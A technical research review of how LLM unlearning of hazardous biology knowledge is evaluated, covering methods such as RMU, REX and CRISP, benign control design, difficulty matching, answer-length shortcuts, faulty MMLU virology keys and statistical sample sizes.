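The one-point fall in the total, from 58.1 to 57.1, is equivalent to about 140 questions. Virology accounts for nearly a third of these, and computer security, the subject closest to the other half of the forget set, accounts for about 20 more. The rest are spread thinly over the other subjects. The loss in virology was almost total, but someone who saw only the overall scores would reasonably assume a small loss in every subject.

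*PreUnlearn* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting texts at three distances from the forget set. The damage was greatest for the nearest texts and smallest for the farthest, for every combination of model and unlearning algorithm. Most of MMLU covers subjects far from virology, so the total MMLU score gives little information about the subjects most at risk.

### What later papers report

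Many papers from 2025 and 2026 still report only a total MMLU score. *EvoMU* (2026) gives overall MMLU accuracy beside WMDP-Bio, and *ICCU* pools all 57 subjects. *UnlearningSoup* also reports only the MMLU total, and it merges the biology and cybersecurity hazard scores into a single number, the square root of the average of their squares. This number doesn't show which of the two kinds of knowledge a method removed. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds a second benign test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag is useful for detecting general damage, but it is even further from virology than most of MMLU.

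A large drop in the total MMLU score can show that unlearning did broad damage. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score to 25.7% with their own method, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. That is a net loss of about 830 correct answers, five times the number of virology questions in MMLU, so the damage must have been broad. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, reduced the same model to 26% on WMDP-Bio and 54% on MMLU, which also points to losses well beyond virology. The totals don't show how much virology knowledge the model kept in either case.

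These papers also tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, and both reported lower scores than the 2024 WMDP paper. MMLU after RMU was 57.1% in the WMDP paper, 55% in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and 49.4% in *Distinguishable Deletion*. The WMDP-Bio scores were 31.2%, 29% and 25.6%, respectively. Three runs with different software and settings are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that lowering the hazard score by the last few points can reduce MMLU by several points. They are also a good reason to compare methods only at similar hazard scores.

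*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) did report biology separately. Its method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. CRISP finds the features that are much more active on hazardous papers than on general biology papers, then trains the model to suppress them. Its retain set is the general biology collection that Li and colleagues had published but not used.

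CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 76.8% to 74.1% on half of the high school and college biology questions (the other half was used for tuning) and from 68.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio. RMU lowered the general biology score further, to 67.8%, and the WMDP-Bio score less, to 34.5%. After correction for chance, CRISP kept 95% of the general biology score and 14% of the WMDP-Bio score, compared with 83% and 22% for RMU. CRISP was therefore clearly more selective than RMU on high school and college biology.

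Ashuach and colleagues argue that a model should still be able to explain how the immune system responds to viral infections. But they tested high school and college biology, where RMU had not done its worst damage, and gave no separate virology score. Their other test comes somewhat closer to measuring this ability. Another model graded the fluency of texts written in response to 100 prompts, some on general concepts such as genetics and others on concepts near the target, such as infection. On a scale from 0 to 2, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU. CRISP again did better, but the model still lost more than a third of its original fluency, a loss that does not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

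Evaluators can also look for damage before choosing test questions. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's internal features before and after RMU to predict which categories of question the model will do worse on. On three models, its predictions were more accurate than random guesses and a simple baseline. Such a tool could help evaluators choose the right subjects to test, although they would still need good questions on them.

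### Removable experts and the subjects they take with them

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., October 2026) contains one of the more useful breakdowns of MMLU. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Jin and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. In all three models, the router picks eight experts per token.

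The idea is to gather the hazardous knowledge in a few experts and then delete them:

1. Count how often each expert handles text from the WMDP forget set and how often it handles general educational web pages. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text may change only the copies, and general text may change only the originals. Two additional losses teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere.
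3. Delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to remove hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

A developer could keep the copies in a version for approved users and publicly release a version without them. The table compares the original models with the versions that lack the copies, before any further training.

| | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | Ten biology and health subjects | Other subjects | Share of MMLU fall due to the ten |
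|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 → 32.4 | 82.4 → 77.2 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 | 57% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 29.6 | 85.0 → 81.0 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 → 33.6 | 74.3 → 68.7 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 | 58% |

The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but account for 57–75% of the fall. Virology alone cannot explain this, because a 20-point fall across the ten subjects' roughly 2,100 questions is a loss of about 420 correct answers, more than twice the number of virology questions in MMLU. REX must therefore have damaged knowledge of a wide range of ordinary biology and medicine. Its general training text was educational web pages, so nothing in the procedure specifically protected these subjects.

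According to the paper's abstract, deleting the experts changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. That figure compares the altered model with and without the copies. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the score falls by 5.2 points. The deletion also contributes less to the fall in WMDP-Bio scores than the method's name suggests. On all three models, RMU accounted for more than half of the total reduction. Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% after the deletion, and the round of RMU lowered that to 32.4%.

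Comparing REX with RMU alone gave different results on two of the models. On Gemma 4, RMU reduced the WMDP-Bio score to 29.2% and the score on the ten subjects to 60.4%, almost the same as the 59.8% under REX. On Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues applied the RMU step from their own procedure directly to the original model. The WMDP-Bio score fell to 33.3%, less than four points above the REX result, but the score on the ten subjects stayed at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% under REX. RMU was therefore far more selective than REX on Intern-S2 by the usual standard.

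Even this good result could conceal a collapse in virology, although a score across ten subjects dilutes a loss in one subject less than a score across all 57 does. Intern-S2's drop of 2.9 points across the ten subjects is a loss of about 61 questions, and Yi-34B lost 58 questions on virology alone in 2024.

Jin and colleagues instead think that RMU alone mostly stopped Intern-S2 from answering the hazard questions, while the deletion removed the knowledge itself along with related knowledge. They trained both versions further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material taken out. WMDP-Bio rose back to 81.0% after RMU alone and to 64.6% after REX. It reached only 55.0% when they put the copies back for this training and deleted them again afterwards. The knowledge lost under REX was harder to recover, but much of it still returned.

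### Is introductory virology a control or part of the target?

Jin and colleagues describe the loss in neighbouring subjects as knowledge removed along with the target, "rather than general capability at large". This in effect moves those subjects out of the control group. The same choice arises for the 2024 virology questions, on which scores collapsed after RMU. The collapse is a failure if the questions are benign controls, but a success if they test knowledge that a safe model should lack.

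Li and colleagues wrote of their own results that RMU "unlearns too much" and called for more precise methods. Under their colour scheme, a model should lose expert-level virology, and MMLU's questions on epidemiology and families of viruses are far below that level. Students, nurses and anyone who wants to understand a vaccine have good reasons to ask about these topics. The damage can also reach very general questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a model altered with RMU got the lowest score, 1, on a question about how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry, while the original model scored at least 7. The example was chosen because it was striking, so it does not show how common such failures are.

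The virology loss probably reflects RMU's imprecision rather than deliberate caution, judging by an experiment outside biology. Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, and meant to preserve jurisprudence, which is not hazardous. The model's jurisprudence score still fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, leaving only about 26% of its margin above guessing. When they made the model forget economics instead, its econometrics score fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. RMU seems to badly damage some closely related subjects whether or not they are hazardous.

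WMDP includes expert-level virology as a precursor of dangerous knowledge. The case for counting introductory virology as part of the unlearning target extends this reasoning, since introductory knowledge is a precursor of expert knowledge. A model that does not know how viruses reproduce will presumably give poor guidance on modifying one. Giving approved researchers the unaltered model, as Li and colleagues suggest, would also reduce the harm from removing too much knowledge.

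The results of Jin and colleagues give some empirical support to the view that lasting removal may require some loss of nearby knowledge. On Intern-S2, the version that kept its neighbouring subjects regained almost all of its hazard score in further training, while the version that had lost them regained less. On Gemma 4, where RMU and REX had damaged the neighbouring subjects equally, the two versions ended fairly close together after the same training, at 60.8% and 55.7%. But a more forceful intervention could also cause lasting removal and the loss of nearby knowledge independently, and results from two models are not enough to show which explanation is right.

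Sondej and Yang give a reason to doubt that losing related benign knowledge shows that hazardous knowledge was thoroughly removed. They think the disruption of benign biological concepts may explain why retraining on unrelated biology text can bring hazardous facts back. If so, a model whose knowledge of introductory virology was damaged may score badly on WMDP-Bio because it can no longer interpret the questions, even though the hazardous facts remain in its weights.

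The precursor argument also has no obvious stopping point. Cell biology is a precursor of virology, and chemistry is a precursor of cell biology, so the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any loss. Asking what people can easily find elsewhere doesn't help either, because introductory virology is in textbooks, but many WMDP-Bio questions also come from open-access papers.

The first view is more convincing for measuring selectivity. Nobody wrote the MMLU virology questions to represent hazardous knowledge, and Li and colleagues chose the subject in advance as a test of what RMU preserves. Reclassifying it after seeing the scores would mean no method could fail. A developer could reasonably give up introductory virology for safety, but should say so before the test and choose another control close to the new boundary.

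The result for Zephyr-7B depends heavily on which subject is used as the control. Its hazard score fell by 27.6 points more than its college biology score, but only 6.0 points more than its virology score, and most of that 6.0-point difference comes from virology's lower starting score.

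## In what respects must a benign control match the hazard items?

A drop in the hazard score while the control score holds steady is good evidence of selective unlearning only if the two sets of questions differ only in hazard. WMDP-Bio and its usual controls differ in many other ways, and each difference can lead to a different false conclusion.

| Property | Mismatch | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
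| Difficulty | The control is much easier for the unaltered model | An even loss across all of biology looks selective |
| Specialism | The control covers a distant field | Safe virology looks intact when it has gone |
| Vocabulary | Only the hazard items contain technical virus terms | A model that fails on any text with such terms seems to have lost only dangerous facts |
| Reasoning steps | The control needs longer chains of reasoning | Slight general damage looks like a heavy loss of harmless knowledge |
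| Answer format | Hazard items need written answers, and the control is multiple-choice | A model that can no longer write looks selectively altered |
| Guessability | The control's answer options give away more answers | Harmless knowledge seems to survive when only test-taking tricks have |
| Answer key | The control has more wrong keys | A large loss of harmless knowledge looks small |
| Exposure in training | The control's facts, or its exact questions, are more common in training text | The loss of rarely seen facts looks like the loss of hazardous ones |

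Specialism and vocabulary are the hardest to match because a harmless question about the same viruses, in the same technical terms, can easily become a hazard-proxy item. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on training models without hazardous text, left MMLU's virology questions out of their benign control because the topics overlap with WMDP-Bio. For biology, they kept only the high school and college questions.

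The control should match the hazard items in number of reasoning steps because errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 98% of the time, and slight general damage lowers this to 90%. Its score falls from 98% to 90% on one-step questions, but from 92% to 66% on four-step questions. WMDP-Bio largely tests recall, so a control full of multi-step problems would exaggerate the collateral loss.

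Benign controls should use the same answer format as the hazard items, because format affects how much knowledge loss a test detects. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), knowledge that the models should have kept suffered most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple-choice ones. An evaluator who tested hazards with written answers and controls with multiple choice could therefore mistake indiscriminate damage for selective removal. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) recommends against using MMLU to measure a model's remaining usefulness, since a model can score well even after it has become less able to write fluently.

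Exposure is difficult to check because few developers publish their training data. MMLU has been public since 2020 and WMDP only since 2024, so models have had more chances to memorise MMLU's questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found possible signs of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model might keep a memorised answer after losing the understanding behind it. The facts tested also differ in exposure, since high school biology is in many textbooks while a WMDP-Bio answer may come from a handful of papers. If general damage to a model erases rarely seen facts first, the hazard score will fall further than the benign score for reasons unrelated to hazard.

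### Equal drops and unequal losses

Difficulty deserves the most attention because it distorts even the chance-corrected retention, which ignores partial knowledge. Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse tests, allows for it. In one simple version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. Rearranging gives the *log-odds*, corrected for guessing:

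θ − *b* = ln[(P − *g*) / (1 − P)]

A loss of ability has the same size on this scale whatever the difficulty of the question, which is not true on the percentage scale. The table shows what happens when a model loses one unit of ability on everything, so the loss is not selective.

| Questions | Before | After | Fall in points | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.5% | 82.6% | 9.9 | 85% |
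| Medium | 62.5% | 45.2% | 17.3 | 54% |
| Hard | 32.5% | 27.9% | 4.6 | 39% |

If the control is easy and the hazard items are of medium difficulty, this even loss looks selective by both measures. If the control is hard, one measure shows a larger loss on the hazard items and the other shows a larger loss on the control.

Log-odds will also mislead if unlearning deletes each known fact with equal probability, because retention will then be the same at every level of difficulty. Nobody knows which description better fits a given unlearning method. The practical solution is to start both sets at the same score, so that all three measures depend only on the score after unlearning and agree about which set lost more.

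*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) comes close to matching starting scores in an experiment on questions about authors. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% on the forget questions and 50.2% on the retained ones. Negative preference optimisation lowered the forget score by 22.9 points and the retained score by 15.8. The method was therefore modestly selective, and a difference in average starting scores cannot explain that selectivity.

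Log-odds are also a useful check on the 2024 results for RMU. Zephyr-7B started at 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 68.1% on college biology, so the two tests were about equally difficult for it. After RMU, its log-odds fell by 2.47 on WMDP-Bio and by 0.26 on college biology. Yi-34B started with a much higher score on college biology than on WMDP-Bio, but its log-odds still fell by 3.21 on WMDP-Bio and only 0.45 on college biology. Unequal difficulty therefore does not explain why RMU looks selective when college biology is the control.

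A correction of this kind fails near the top and bottom of the scale. If a control is so easy that the original model scores 99.8%, a loss of two units of ability would lower the score only to 98.7%, which most readers would call intact. The same loss would lower a score of 62.5% to 33.9%. This masking of losses near the top of the scale is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* occurs when a score is already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so further losses hardly show. An evaluator should avoid controls on which the original model scores close to either extreme.

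### A precedent from neuropsychology

Researchers who study brain damage have argued about the same problem for decades. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, described four patients recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. One of them could identify 90% of pictures of inanimate objects but only 6% of pictures of animals and plants. The illness seemed to have removed knowledge of living things and left the rest intact, much as unlearning tries to do with hazardous biology.

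However, living things may be harder to identify, because they tend to have rarer names, have more complex pictures and be less familiar. Warrington and Shallice had balanced the two sets for word frequency, and in a further experiment they also took familiarity into account. The patient in that experiment, a different one, still identified only 13% of the animals, compared with 60% of the objects. But in 1992 two separate studies, one by Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin and the other by Funnell and Sheridan, reported patients whose apparent deficit for living things disappeared once the pictures were equally familiar.

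Later work suggests that familiarity was only part of the explanation. In *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007) tested seven patients who had survived the same infection. The patients named 61% of the animals and 83% of the manufactured objects in a set of 30 animal-object pairs, closely matched for familiarity, word frequency, word length and how easily people can picture them. The gap was significant in six of the seven patients.

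They then asked for more specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird" and "Rolls-Royce" instead of "car". The scores were 28% for animals and 34% for objects, a difference that was no longer reliable. Lambon Ralph and colleagues think the original gap arose because animals resemble one another more than objects of different types do, which makes them easier to confuse. Makes of car, however, resemble one another about as much as kinds of bird do. The specific test had only 14 pictures in each category, so it could have missed a modest deficit. Still, the gap shrank by about three quarters even in log-odds, so the lower overall scores don't fully explain why it shrank.

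The same paper includes a simulation directly relevant to unlearning. The researchers trained a small neural network on invented animals and objects, then damaged it in two ways. Removing connections at random harmed both categories about equally. Adding random noise to the same connections harmed the animal category much more than the object category, although the network had no separate store of animal knowledge.

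RMU also pushes a model's internal activations towards a random direction. If the answer options in WMDP-Bio are more alike than those in an introductory biology test, noise that affects all of biology evenly could lower the WMDP-Bio score more than the introductory score, and this could be mistaken for selective removal of hazardous knowledge. An evaluator should therefore match the two tests on how similar their answer options are, as well as on average difficulty.

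Neuropsychologists rarely have test results from before a patient's illness, so they compare the patient with healthy people, who often name nearly every picture. Laws argues in *Categories, Controls and Ceilings* that a valid comparison needs a healthy group that scores below ceiling, and reports that no study in his review of the field met this standard. Unlearning researchers, by contrast, can always test the original model, and can choose questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

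### How matching can mislead

Equalising difficulty by keeping only the questions that the original model answers correctly can make a model that has lost nothing appear to have selectively lost knowledge, even though both sets start at 100%.

A model might know the answers to 40% of 400 hazard-proxy questions and 80% of 400 benign questions, and guess among four options on the rest.

| | Hazard-proxy | Benign |
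|---|---|---|
| Known | 160 | 320 |
| Lucky guesses | 60 | 20 |
| Questions kept | 220 | 340 |
| Correct on a second test, with new guesses | 175 | 325 |
| Second score on the kept questions | 79.5% | 95.6% |

The hazard score has fallen by 20.5 points and the control score by 4.4, even though the model has not changed. This is *regression to the mean*. Questions chosen because the model did well on them include some lucky guesses, and that luck does not repeat. A model may answer identical prompts the same way every time, but unlearning changes its weights, and even a small change can alter its guesses.

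Less drastic matching has the same flaw. If an evaluator picks the benign questions that looked hardest and the hazard-proxy questions that looked easiest, each group's measured difficulty will tend to move back towards the average of its own pool on a second test.

The remedy is to choose the questions with one set of results and measure the starting score with another. An evaluator could ask each question several times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and use half of the runs for each purpose. The evaluator could also estimate difficulty from the results of several other unaltered models. The benign and hazard questions should match in their whole spread of difficulty, because a set of medium questions and a mixture of very easy and very hard ones can have the same average score but change by different amounts after the same damage to the model.

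To assess unlearning, an evaluator can sort questions by difficulty and compare harmless with hazard-proxy questions at each level, without discarding most of them. Exam designers use a similar method with test-takers, sorting them by ability and comparing groups within each level. This lets them detect *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

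Here are invented results for an altered model, with difficulty estimated from other models:

| Difficulty | Harmless: right / wrong | Hazard-proxy: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 128 / 32 (80%) | 32 / 8 (80%) |
| Hard | 16 / 24 (40%) | 64 / 96 (40%) |
| All | 144 / 56 (72%) | 96 / 104 (48%) |

Overall, the model does 24 points worse on the hazard-proxy questions. Within each level there is no difference, so the entire gap comes from the larger number of hard questions in the hazard set. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the levels into one number:

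odds ratio = Σ(harmless right × hazard wrong / *N*) ÷ Σ(harmless wrong × hazard right / *N*)

*N* is the number of questions at each level, here 200. Both sums come to 12.8, so the ratio is 1, meaning no difference. Ignoring difficulty would give a ratio of about 2.8.

Differential item functioning is also useful in its original form, with models as the test-takers. Suppose an altered model scores 60% on general biology. If unaltered models with the same general biology score do much better on WMDP-Bio, general weakness cannot account for the altered model's low hazard score. But the method shows only that a gap exists, and the gap could come from vocabulary or answer format instead of hazard.

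### Questions that give away the answer

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model without the relevant knowledge can score well above the 25% usually assumed. If Zephyr-7B lost all its knowledge of the subject and always chose the longest answer, its score would drop from 63.7% to 46%, and its chance-corrected retention would be a misleading 54%.

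The RMU models in Li and colleagues' experiments scored between 30.7% and 34.0%, well below 46%. The original models may have made little use of answer length. If they did use it, RMU must have removed more than hazardous facts, since picking a long answer requires no knowledge of virology.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with such shortcuts by giving three models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been expected to choose correctly on only about 179, so the models were clearly using the same clues. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for at least one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, because its reported training data ends before WMDP was released.

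O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaned subsets. The first leaves out the 405 questions and keeps 868. The second has 1,076 questions and is for a different format, in which the model is not shown the four options together. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. This subset leaves out 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

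The shortcuts had a large effect. An unaltered model trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored 73.33% on the 405 shortcut questions and 43.20% on the other 868. Even a version trained on strictly filtered data scored 49.14% on the shortcut questions.

The 868-question subset has drawbacks, though. Some of the discarded questions probably did test knowledge, since an expert can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. The remaining questions are also harder: the same unaltered model scored 18 points above guessing on them, compared with 28 on the full set, which leaves less room to measure a loss.

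Benign controls need the same removal of shortcuts as the hazard items, because shortcuts can raise their scores too. Suppose a model with no relevant knowledge can still score 45% on a benign test, and unlearning lowers a model's score on that test from 70% to 60%. The usual correction subtracts the 25% expected from random guessing, which gives a retention of 35/45, or 78%. Subtracting 45% instead gives 15/25, or 60%. Cleaning only the hazard items therefore makes unlearning seem to preserve more benign knowledge than it does. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own MMLU controls with a standard testing program's default settings, which do not remove shortcuts. An evaluator should also match difficulty after the cleaning, since removing guessable questions lowers the starting score.

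### Faulty answers in the virology control

MMLU's virology questions are the standard control closest to WMDP-Bio, but many of them are defective. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, human experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound. Of the rest, 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct, 14 were unclear, and 10 had unclear options, no correct answer or more than one. In college biology 98 questions were sound, and in high school biology 95 were. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

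Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys are fairly simple, so the errors probably arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook's website or files. Agreement between the annotators was good but not perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement), so the exact number of errors depends partly on judgement.

These errors keep even a knowledgeable model from scoring high on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all 100 questions but 91% on the 43 sound ones, so it matched the key on about 21 of the 57 faulty questions, or 37%, not far above guessing. More than half of the test is therefore a poor measure of how much virology a model knows.

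On a question with a wrong answer key, a knowledgeable model usually gets no credit, while a model that guesses gets credit a quarter of the time. Forgetting virology can therefore raise the score on these questions, which partly offsets the loss on correctly keyed ones. So wrong keys cannot explain the collapse in virology after RMU, which was probably larger than the published scores suggest.

About 81% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's above-guessing score came from sound questions. If the same was true of Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on sound virology questions from about 77% to 27%, a fall of 50 points, compared with 32.5 points on WMDP-Bio. This estimate is very rough because it applies one strong model's pattern to a much weaker one. But it suggests that faulty answer keys may entirely explain why the hazard score fell 6.0 points more than the virology score in the published results,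 a difference that was already only a weak sign of selectivity.

Keeping only the sound questions would solve this problem but leave a very small test. The full subject has 166 questions, so perhaps 71 are sound, and a score on 71 questions has a standard error of up to six points.

### How many questions a control needs

The original and altered models should answer the same questions, so that the evaluator can use a paired test. Questions with the same result both times then tell the evaluator nothing about the direction of change. What matters is how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares these two counts, and the number of questions it needs is approximately

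*n* = [1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

Here *d* is the net loss and *D* is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. For a 5-point loss in which 10% of answers get worse and 5% get better, *d* is 0.05 and *D* is 0.15:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384]² / 0.0025 ≈ 469

The last column of the next table shows how many questions each model would need if the two answered different sets and the original scored 70%.

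| Net loss | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions, paired | Questions per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 5% | 469 | 1,377 |
| 5 points | 15% | 10% | 783 | 1,377 |
| 10 points | 15% | 5% | 155 | 356 |
| 10 points | 20% | 10% | 234 | 356 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed, but it helps less when many answers change in both directions. WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions are enough for every row of the table, while the 144 in MMLU's college biology test are too few for any of them. Experts could realistically write 100 questions by hand, but a control of that size could reliably detect only losses of about 14 points or more, even if just 5% of answers improved.

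With a small control, it is easy to conclude that a model was not damaged when there is too little evidence to tell. Zephyr-7B answered 98 college biology questions correctly before RMU and 91 afterwards. Li and colleagues' subject scores do not show how many individual answers changed, but if 14 changed from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from −1 to 11 percentage points. The loss would not be statistically significant, but the model could still have lost a substantial part of its college biology knowledge.

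To support a claim that harmless knowledge survived, an evaluator should set a tolerable loss in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. If unlearning caused no net loss but 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 250 questions (with a one-sided 5% risk of error and an 80% chance of success).

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* reports intervals of this kind, calculated with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the same questions and recalculates the change each time. With one gentle unlearning method, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the retained questions rose by 0.3 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.6. This is good evidence that the method did not harm the knowledge those questions cover, although the forget score fell by only 2.0 points.

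## How much safe expertise is lost next to the hazardous topics?

After RMU, Zephyr-7B got about half of a set of safe questions on the topics closest to WMDP-Bio wrong, although its general biology scores had barely changed. Diamant and colleagues reported this in August 2026 in the paper introducing WMDP++, which extends WMDP with 100 adjacent control questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B's score on the adjacent biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. Its overall MMLU score fell from 58.7% to 57.6%, and its score on MMLU's high school and college biology questions fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

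A loss of this size would matter to anyone using the model for ordinary virology. But a language model wrote the questions and no biologist checked them, so the result may be unreliable.

### How a language model wrote the questions

Diamant and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the WMDP questions and had it suggest 25 categories for each domain. The model then wrote four questions per category, working on five categories at a time, for a total of 100 questions per domain.

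The biology prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a molecular biologist and virologist and write PhD-level questions that matched WMDP-Bio in format, style and technical depth. The questions were to focus on mechanisms, structural biology, evolutionary history and diagnostic principles, and to avoid protocols for producing or enhancing pathogens.

Three language models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-5.2 itself) then judged whether each question and its answer were correct, whether the question needed professional knowledge, and whether it could give practical help to someone planning harm. A human expert also reviewed the cybersecurity questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. No expert reviewed the biology questions, because this would have taken too much of highly specialised experts' time. WMDP's own questions did have expert review. Diamant and colleagues argue that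 the cybersecurity review supports the whole process.

The judges' safety test was also too weak for this purpose. WMDP-Bio's own questions are safe to publish, so many of them would probably pass it. A new question could therefore count as safe while testing the knowledge that unlearning aims to remove. This is a real risk because GPT-5.2 had the WMDP questions and instructions to imitate their subject matter. Only a specialist could say how many of the 100 questions test that knowledge.

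### Results for five methods

Besides RMU, Diamant and colleagues tested four methods:

- Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to avoid words that it associates with an expert on the topic.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats hazardous texts as answers to avoid, and damages the model more slowly than gradient ascent does.
- SimNPO is a version of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model.
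- OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning update the part that overlaps with the gradients of a small retain set.

The table shows scores in per cent, with chance-corrected retention in brackets. For each model, it orders the methods by how far adjacent retention exceeds hazard retention.

| | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | School and college biology | Adjacent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B, unaltered** | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
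| RMU | 31.7 (16%) | 57.6 (97%) | 69.2 (94%) | 47 (30%) |
| SimNPO | 45.6 (50%) | 47.4 (66%) | 60.1 (75%) | 67 (58%) |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 (14%) | 52.7 (82%) | 57.7 (70%) | 36 (15%) |
| NPO | 25.3 (1%) | 42.3 (51%) | 37.4 (26%) | 26 (1%) |
| ELM | 26.6 (4%) | 52.8 (82%) | 46.3 (45%) | 28 (4%) |
| **Llama-3-8B, unaltered** | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| ELM | 33.2 (19%) | 53.9 (82%) | 66.3 (83%) | 48 (31%) |
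| OrthoGrad | 27.4 (5%) | 53.8 (82%) | 62.1 (75%) | 38 (17%) |
| NPO | 29.5 (10%) | 49.0 (68%) | 54.2 (59%) | 36 (15%) |
| SimNPO | 26.1 (2%) | 37.1 (35%) | 41.9 (34%) | 29 (5%) |
| RMU | 25.0 (none) | 40.2 (43%) | 37.9 (26%) | 26 (1%) |

No method is clearly selective when the adjacent questions are the control. The largest gap is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5, for RMU on Zephyr-7B, which kept 30% of its score on the adjacent questions and 16% of its score on the hazardous ones. For the same model, the gap is 78 points when school and college biology is the control. SimNPO on Zephyr-7B was the only version to keep more than a third of its adjacent score, but it also kept half of its hazard score.

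The methods rank in nearly opposite order on the two models. RMU comes first on Zephyr-7B and last on Llama-3-8B, and ELM does the opposite, so a developer could not use this table to choose a method for a third model.

On Llama-3-8B, RMU damaged general biology almost as badly as the adjacent topics, and MMLU fell by 20 points. When the damage is this broad, an adjacent control adds little, because the usual scores already show it. The cause may be the settings, which Diamant and colleagues chose themselves for Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr-7B, they used the altered model that Li and colleagues had released. They report an α of 5 for Llama-3-8B. If this is the weight of the retain loss, it is 240 times smaller than the weight for Zephyr-7B.

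Two other results support this explanation. RMU did much less damage to general biology when Ashuach and colleagues applied it to the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. *RippleBench* found that the damage from RMU followed nearly the same pattern on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B.

For the methods they tuned themselves, Diamant and colleagues looked for a sharp fall in the hazard score with little loss on MMLU, and did not use the adjacent questions. The table therefore shows the results of tuning in the usual way, and some of these methods might protect adjacent knowledge better if tuned to do so.

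### Which conclusions survive the weaknesses

The adjacent questions match WMDP-Bio in topic but are easier. The unaltered models scored 98% and 100% on them, compared with 66% and 69% on WMDP-Bio. Knowledge tends to look better preserved when it is tested with easy questions, so the difference in difficulty favours the unlearning methods. That difference alone could explain the small advantages in adjacent retention, but not why they are so small.

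RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 2.5 log-odds units on WMDP-Bio and 4.5 on the adjacent questions. The second figure is unreliable because it depends on the two questions that the unaltered model got wrong. But even if the unaltered model's true accuracy were 93%, about the lowest figure consistent with 98 correct answers out of 100, the adjacent loss would be about 3.2 units. The adjacent loss was therefore large, but it is unclear whether it was larger or smaller than the loss on WMDP-Bio.

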